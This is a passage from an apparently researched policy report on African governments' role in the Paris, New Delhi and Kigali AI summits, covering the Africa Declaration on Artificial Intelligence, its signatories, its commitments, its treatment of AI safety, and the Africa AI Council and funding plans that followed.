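The signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity. This is firmer than the Bletchley text, in which governments only welcomed policies that "could help". Neither text commits a specific sum. The signatories also acknowledged the African Union's continental AI strategy alongside the work of the OECD, the G7 and the European Union, and listed the Kigali summit first among the coming events for following up their commitments. The Bletchley Declaration had not given African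 institutions this recognition.

### Current AI

Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco helped to found the summit's main new institution, a platform for "public interest AI" which the summit launched as Current AI. A footnote to the statement lists them as founding members with Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India and Slovenia, but does not list Rwanda.

Current AI began with $400 million and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Kabogo and Thigo in Nation.Africa's *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (2025). It was to pay for good datasets, open-source tools and ways of holding AI systems to account. The statement's description includes technical assistance, computing power, training and audit. Auditing is the closest of these to safety work, but the description does not mention dangerous capabilities.

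French officials credited African governments with part of the idea. TechTrendsKE reported that the officials had talked with several of these governments in the year before the summit about what they needed from AI, and that the answers "influenced this big General Interest AI initiative". If so, African governments shaped an outcome of the Paris summit while it was being prepared, which nobody has shown for Bletchley Park or Seoul. But founding membership does not show how much say they have over the money, and the announcements list no contribution from Kenya, Nigeria or Morocco.

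### Why the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign

Britain, which hosted the first summit, refused to sign the Paris statement. A British spokesperson said the statement did not offer enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with national security, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

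The United States gave no immediate reason. Its vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector just as it's taking off", which suggests a motive but is not an official explanation. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the two governments had very different reasons.

Britain's complaint about national security overlaps with the earlier safety agenda, since the testing statement at Bletchley Park also covered dangers to national security. Britain was not objecting to the new subjects as such, since it supported a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI that came out of the same summit, as Climate Action noted. For the African signatories, the lack of an American signature probably matters more. Most of the leading developers are American, and the government with the most influence over them is not bound, even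 politically, by the promise of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

### The argument over "action"

The organisers thought earlier discussion had been too remote from what people wanted. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, made this case in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. People consulted around the world had said they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a part in its design and governance. She wanted to make AI less mysterious, "in a shift from science fiction to reality", and to spend the week on tangible projects.

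African governments had good reason to accept this case. Dalberg reported that 37% of Africans were online, compared with 67% of people worldwide, and that the continent had 1% of the world's data centre capacity. Ministers from Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda and Togo discussed infrastructure, skills, funding and compatible rules. A summit limited to frontier models would have offered them little on any of these subjects.

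Critics thought the organisers had given up too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, was also disappointed. Bouverot's reference to science fiction is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report*, in which experts had just set out the evidence on those risks.

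The critics are right about the thresholds. Governments could have paid for datasets and studied energy use without stopping the work they had begun in Seoul nine months earlier. That work also mattered to poorer countries. Britain can test a frontier model in its own institute, but Senegal or Djibouti has to rely on what developers and other governments agree among themselves. Countries in that position lose more when an international agreement on severe risk lapses, even if their ministers never asked for one.

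### What African participants said about risk

Kabogo and Thigo's article for Nation.Africa is the fullest African account of the summit. They wrote that Kenya had endorsed both the Paris statement and a separate Paris Charter on Public Interest AI, and they listed local relevance, inclusivity and sustainability as the principles for Kenya's participation. They also reported a conversation with Sam Altman of OpenAI and said the company had promised to work with Kenyan technology hubs and start-ups.

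The writers mentioned risk twice. They wanted AI to drive growth while "minimising harm to the environment and vulnerable communities", and they took pride in Kenya's place in the international network of AI safety institutes. They wrote that Kenya was leading the network's efforts to test models for bias and to make them more accurate in Swahili and other languages with little training data. This is the government's own most specific description of Kenya's work in the network, but it gives no results. The two men understood safety broadly enough to include accuracy in these languages, but they did not mention misuse, weapons or loss of control.

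In the article, Kabogo and Thigo mistakenly gave the number of countries that sent participants, over 100, as the number that endorsed the statement.

Abou-Zeid was more direct about harm than the ministers. "AI systems that are not carefully designed can perpetuate existing inequalities," she said, according to the African Union. She called for frameworks to protect citizens' rights and freedoms, and described preserving African languages and traditions as "a crucial ethical issue".

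Tijani's programme included a panel on linguistic diversity and a dinner on disinformation in Africa, a risk that both the Bletchley and Paris texts cover. His ministry's diary describes these subjects but does not quote him on either. In a BBC interview that week, he talked about raising productivity.

Ingabire's reported remarks were about uses of AI. She said that start-ups working with the government had raised the accuracy of a Kinyarwanda language model from about 16% to 86% in roughly eight months, and that farmers needed early warnings "in a language that they understand". She added that talent made up perhaps 60% of Rwanda's AI policy. El Fallah Seghrouchni told MAP that the summit served to demystify AI and widen access to it.

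None of these published remarks deals with severe risk. Panels on language or farming gave speakers little reason to raise it, and the press may have left some remarks out. But in the Kenyan article, a minister and an envoy looked back on the whole summit and could choose their own topics, and they didn't discuss severe risk either.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of its seven working themes. In a preview of the event, the High Commission of India in Nairobi (2026) linked Kenya to another theme, the democratisation of AI resources.

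El Fallah Seghrouchni spoke at a ministerial roundtable chaired by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. She presented a Moroccan vision built on technological sovereignty, innovation and cooperation among countries of the South, according to Le7tv's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Highlights in New Delhi Morocco's Vision*.

Thigo appeared the next day with David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026). Lammy announced support for AI in more than 40 African languages and for a computing cluster at the University of Cape Town, the first in Africa reserved for public institutions. Both are part of the AI for Development programme that Britain launched at Bletchley Park.

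Thigo argued there that much of the Global South has passed on its culture by speech, so models that lack its languages put whole civilisations at risk, a danger he called "almost existential, to be extinct". Researchers on frontier AI normally use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, such as a loss of control over very capable systems. Thigo used it for exclusion from those systems, and his remedies were computing power, local data and trained researchers.

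## Kigali, April 2025: the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence

Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa on 3 and 4 April 2025, less than two months after the Paris summit. The meeting closed with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which lists 52 African countries. Only seven of them had signed any of the texts from Bletchley Park, Seoul or Paris. Most of the declaration is about building an African AI industry, and it covers safety briefly and in general terms.

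### The organisers

Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), a technology policy centre, and the Rwandan ICT ministry organised the summit with the World Economic Forum, according to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025). They chose the theme "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend", a reference to the continent's young and growing workforce. ENA's *Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali* (2025) reported more than 1,000 participants from 95 countries, while allAfrica reported 2,000 delegates.

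Three organisations helped the governments prepare the declaration: C4IR, the Kenyan technology company Qhala, and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments on digital policy. Omilana (2025) wrote in *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* that they "facilitated" the work of more than 50 countries. Omilana also mentions support from the Gates Foundation, but does not give an amount or make clear whether the money paid for the drafting or only for the launch. The article does not identify who wrote the first draft.

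### Who signed

The published list has 54 names: the African Union, Smart Africa and 52 countries. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces it in full, and CIL (2025), a newsletter from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, gives the same breakdown.

Three of the African Union's 55 member states did not sign the declaration: the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. The Republic of the Congo, a different country, did sign. Matata was therefore wrong to write in *Africa’s journey toward ethical AI adoption* that all 55 had endorsed it. The total of 54 may partly explain the error, since it looks like a count of countries. The published accounts do not explain why the three states did not sign.

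All seven African governments that signed in Paris signed again in Kigali. Togo, Ghana and Equatorial Guinea, which had sent ministers to Paris but not signed there, also joined. The declaration was the first text that 45 of the 52 countries had agreed to at any of the four summits.

It is much less clear which individuals signed. The published list names only states and organisations, and no signed copy appears to be public. The declaration ends with wording borrowed from treaties, in which "the undersigned ministers and officials" confirm that they have authority to sign, but like the earlier summit texts, it is not a treaty.

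A signed copy would help show who signed for Nigeria. According to the diary of Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, its minister, Bosun Tijani, spoke in Kigali on 2 and 3 April and flew home on 4 April, the date on the declaration. He may have signed before he left, or an official may have signed for him.

Reports name ministers from five of the countries as present in Kigali: Paula Ingabire of Rwanda, Tijani, Musalia Mudavadi of Kenya, Cina Lawson of Togo and Joyce Nabbosa Ssebugwawo of Uganda. Rwanda's health minister also hosted counterparts from other countries, but allAfrica did not name them. For most of the 52 countries, there is no published evidence that a minister attended.

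### What the governments promised

| Area | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI education for young people at all levels, stronger PhD programmes, public teaching about AI's benefits and risks, and an African AI Scientific Panel |
| Data | A framework for open African datasets and open AI models, with common standards for privacy, exchange and encryption |
| Compute | "Sovereign" computing infrastructure for every region, regional data centres, and affordable access for universities and start-ups |
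| Market | Regional hubs for start-ups, "Africa-first" public purchasing, and sandboxes where firms can try out products under supervision |
| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund |
| Governance | National AI policies in line with the African Union's strategy, a platform for sharing good practice, and rules for moving data across borders |
| Institutions | An Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee |

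The wording is firmer than at the earlier summits, since the governments wrote "we shall" before most of the commitments on talent, data, compute and markets. But they set no deadlines and assigned none of the work to a particular government.

The signatories wrote that the $60 billion fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital, but not who would establish it or how much each country would pay. It would be 150 times the amount that Current AI, the platform for public interest AI, started with in Paris. According to The New Times, Crystal Rugege, who runs C4IR, was more cautious when she presented the declaration, describing the fund as an ambition.

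The compute commitment responds to a complaint raised repeatedly in Kigali. Kate Kallot, who heads the Nairobi data firm Amini, said that importing computing power into Africa cost more than buying it in the United States, so companies had to send their data abroad to train models. Private investment was already under way. Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the Econet Group, announced that more than 3,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, would reach South Africa the following month. He planned another 10,000 across five sites, according to Sabiiti's *Global AI Summit on Africa Opens in Rwanda With Ambitious Commitments*.

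### How the declaration deals with safety

In the preamble, the governments referred to the "foundational outcomes" of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They acknowledged the earlier texts without adopting them, so signing in Kigali did not mean that Zambia, for example, accepted the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm.

The signatories also recognised that AI carries risks and is developing at an "exponential pace". One of their guiding principles is that "safeguards must be implemented to prevent harm", and it also covers privacy, transparency, human dignity, rights and the environment. They wanted strong cybersecurity for data centres and a "safe, inclusive, and competitive" AI economy. They did not define harm or decide who would put the safeguards in place and who would check them.

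The most promising provision for safety is the African AI Scientific Panel. The governments endorsed a body of experts from Africa and the diaspora to promote research on the risks, opportunities, and social and economic effects of AI on the continent. Its remit is wide enough to let members study dangerous capabilities or loss of control if they choose. However, the declaration does not give the panel a budget, a host, a start date or any means of getting information from developers.

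Frontier models, AI-assisted weapons, loss of control, model testing and safety institutes do not appear anywhere in the text.

People in Kigali did discuss some of these subjects. Stephanie Ifayemi of the non-profit Partnership on AI led a panel on trust and safety where speakers considered an African AI safety institute, as she wrote in the organisation's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025). Jennifer Louie of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) spoke at another session on AI safety, according to Ochieng's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025). Rugege is Rwanda's nominee to the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*. The organisers therefore knew about the frontier agenda, and its absence from the declaration probably reflects their priorities.

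Those priorities are defensible, because a country that wants to test AI models needs trained researchers, computing power and data in its own languages, and the declaration aims at all three. Some people in the region thought even this was premature. Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at Signal Risk in Cape Town, questioned in African Business whether the continent could focus on AI while it still lacked enough telephone and electricity infrastructure.

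But researchers and chips contribute to safety only if someone assigns them to it. A month after the summit, a Brookings brief urged the Africa AI Council to set up an expert working group on safety and security immediately, drawing on researchers already active on the continent. The brief argued that advanced AI could harm Africa disproportionately, citing GPT-4's having given advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. It overstated its case in describing Africa as excluded from the international network of safety institutes, since Kenya was a founding member. Still, a working group would have cost little, and the governments could have endorsed it in a sentence, as they did the scientific panel.

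### What Kagame and the ministers said about risk

President Paul Kagame of Rwanda came closer to discussing control of AI than the ministers did. In his opening speech, he acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about AI, "especially regarding privacy and safety". He wanted people to direct AI and "not allow AI to get involved or drive our politics", and warned that unspecified "terrible things" could happen otherwise. He was concerned about political decisions and diplomacy, not about systems that evade their operators. He spent more of the speech on internet access and electricity, skills, and common rules across the continent.

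Ingabire said that innovation and oversight "coexist" in Rwanda, which has ethical guidelines alongside its national AI policy. She named bias and discrimination as concerns, according to Tih (2025), in *Africa’s Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit*. She also described regulatory sandboxes, which allow the government "to test and learn while we are deploying these solutions". Sandboxes test particular products in use, and a product can pass without anyone examining the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

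Tijani told the opening panel about the Nigeria AI Collective, a network of experts that his ministry said would ensure the "safe and ethical use" of AI. At an event the day before, he had warned against over-centralising AI work in Africa and called for many connected centres. He also wanted African countries to know their own goals before cooperating with others, so that they could do so "without compromising our sovereignty". In Techsoma's *Africa's Youth Is Our AI Superpower*, the longest account of his remarks, he spoke about young people, training and African languages but did not mention severe risk.

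Kenya sent Mudavadi, its prime cabinet secretary, who ranks above the ICT minister. He said Kenya was looking at how to keep its AI ecosystem secure, according to NACOSTI's *Kenya to Take Lead in Ethical, Inclusive and Innovation Driven AI Adoption* (2025), but "secure" is the article's paraphrase, and the article lists no measures. He was more forceful in a direct quote, saying "Fear should not drive us out of town on this agenda", by which he could have meant fear of job losses, foreign companies or the technology itself. In the published remarks he talked mainly about education, energy and data centres, and did not mention Kenya's place in the network of safety institutes.

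Ssebugwawo, Uganda's state minister for ICT, argued that AI needs common rules because it crosses borders. "The algorithm doesn't care what flag you fly," she said (Musenze, 2025, *Uganda calls for inclusive AI policies at Kigali Global Summit*). Governments at Bletchley Park had given much the same reason for working together on frontier risk, but she applied it to climate change, public health and fairness between rich and poor. Lerato Mataboge, speaking for the African Union Commission, called for African participation in writing the global rules and a fairer distribution of AI resources (The New Times, *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI summit*).

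### Criticism from civil society

Several organisations welcomed the summit but objected that some important voices were missing from the decisions. CIPESA, which works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa, prepared a joint statement with Mozilla, Pollicy, the Media Institute of Southern Africa and others. In it, they asked African leaders and the summit's organisers for decent AI jobs for Africans, meaningful public participation in governing AI, and resources for inclusive AI development. The statement had 25 signatories when CIPESA published its call for more.

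The declaration partly supports their criticism. Although the summit's theme was the workforce, the signatories promised to train more AI practitioners without mentioning pay, working conditions or people whose jobs AI might replace. The Paris signatories had at least wanted research on working conditions. Civil society appears only once in the Kigali text, as one of four groups from which the Africa AI Council would draw experts.

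In *AI Is Not Africa's Savior*, Okolo (2025) warned more broadly against "technosolutionism", the habit of treating social and economic problems as if technology alone could solve them.

The organisers do not appear to have replied publicly to the joint statement.

### The Africa AI Council

The council is the part of the declaration that has advanced furthest. Smart Africa announced it in Rabat on 4 February 2025 and planned to present 15 members in Kigali, according to CIO Africa's *Africa AI Council launches to drive continent's AI innovation* (2025). Smart Africa's steering committee approved the council on 2 April, but the board did not name the members until November, after receiving more than 400 applications.

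Seven of the Africa AI Council's 15 members are ministers, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). They come from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. William Kabogo, Tijani and Ingabire represent the three governments that signed at all four summits and so have already accepted the language on catastrophic harm.

The eight independent members include executives from Google, Microsoft, Orange and the AI company InstaDeep, along with the Africa director of the Gates Foundation. Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, and Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, bring research and language expertise. The council includes no trade union and no organisation that works mainly on human rights, so it only weakly meets the request for public participation. Its membership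 also fits poorly with the declaration's first principle, sovereignty, because foreign technology companies can directly influence recommendations on African data and computing.

The council first met in person on the sidelines of a telecoms trade show in Barcelona, according to *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, March 2026). A Smart Africa director described progress on coordinating policies, training and partnerships, but the report lists no specific decisions.

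On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to support the council, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The collective will bring together officials, researchers and companies for short projects, each on one question from the council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. The council has no working group dedicated to safety, which Brookings had recommended, though the governance group could take up the subject. The announcement gave no dates for the first projects. It did not mention the African AI Scientific Panel, and neither did the press release that introduced the council's members.

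### The fund and the national institutions

Evidence that anyone has paid into the $60 billion fund is hard to find. Current investment is far below that target. African start-ups raised a little over $200 million for AI in two years, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality*, and four countries received more than 83% of the funding for AI start-ups in early 2025.

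Two other funding plans have appeared since, but neither should be counted as money for the Kigali fund. In October 2026, the African Development Bank and UNDP were starting to implement their AI 10 Billion programme in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The next month, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a new $10 billion fund for AI in Africa (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

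The firmest financial commitment in Kigali was far smaller, at $7.5 million over three years. It came in an agreement Ingabire signed with the Gates Foundation for a Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which would expand the use of AI in health, farming and education. Rwanda was also planning a national AI Authority with support from UNDP. Fatmata Sesay, UNDP's representative in Rwanda, mentioned it at the summit but did not say what powers it would have, including whether it could test models.

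In June 2026, Tijani launched his vision for a Nigerian National AI Trust, described as the first institution of its kind in the world (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*). He discussed it with officials and business leaders at a two-day meeting hosted by Warwick Business School in London, one of three such meetings and the only one outside Nigeria. The trust was then still a proposal under consultation.

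The Africa Public Interest AI Council, a body with a similar name to Smart Africa's council, appeared in October 2026. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that the two are separate and that the new council will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and the risks of AI to democracy. Its agenda is much closer to what the civil society groups had asked for in Kigali, but it can only advise and has no role under the declaration.
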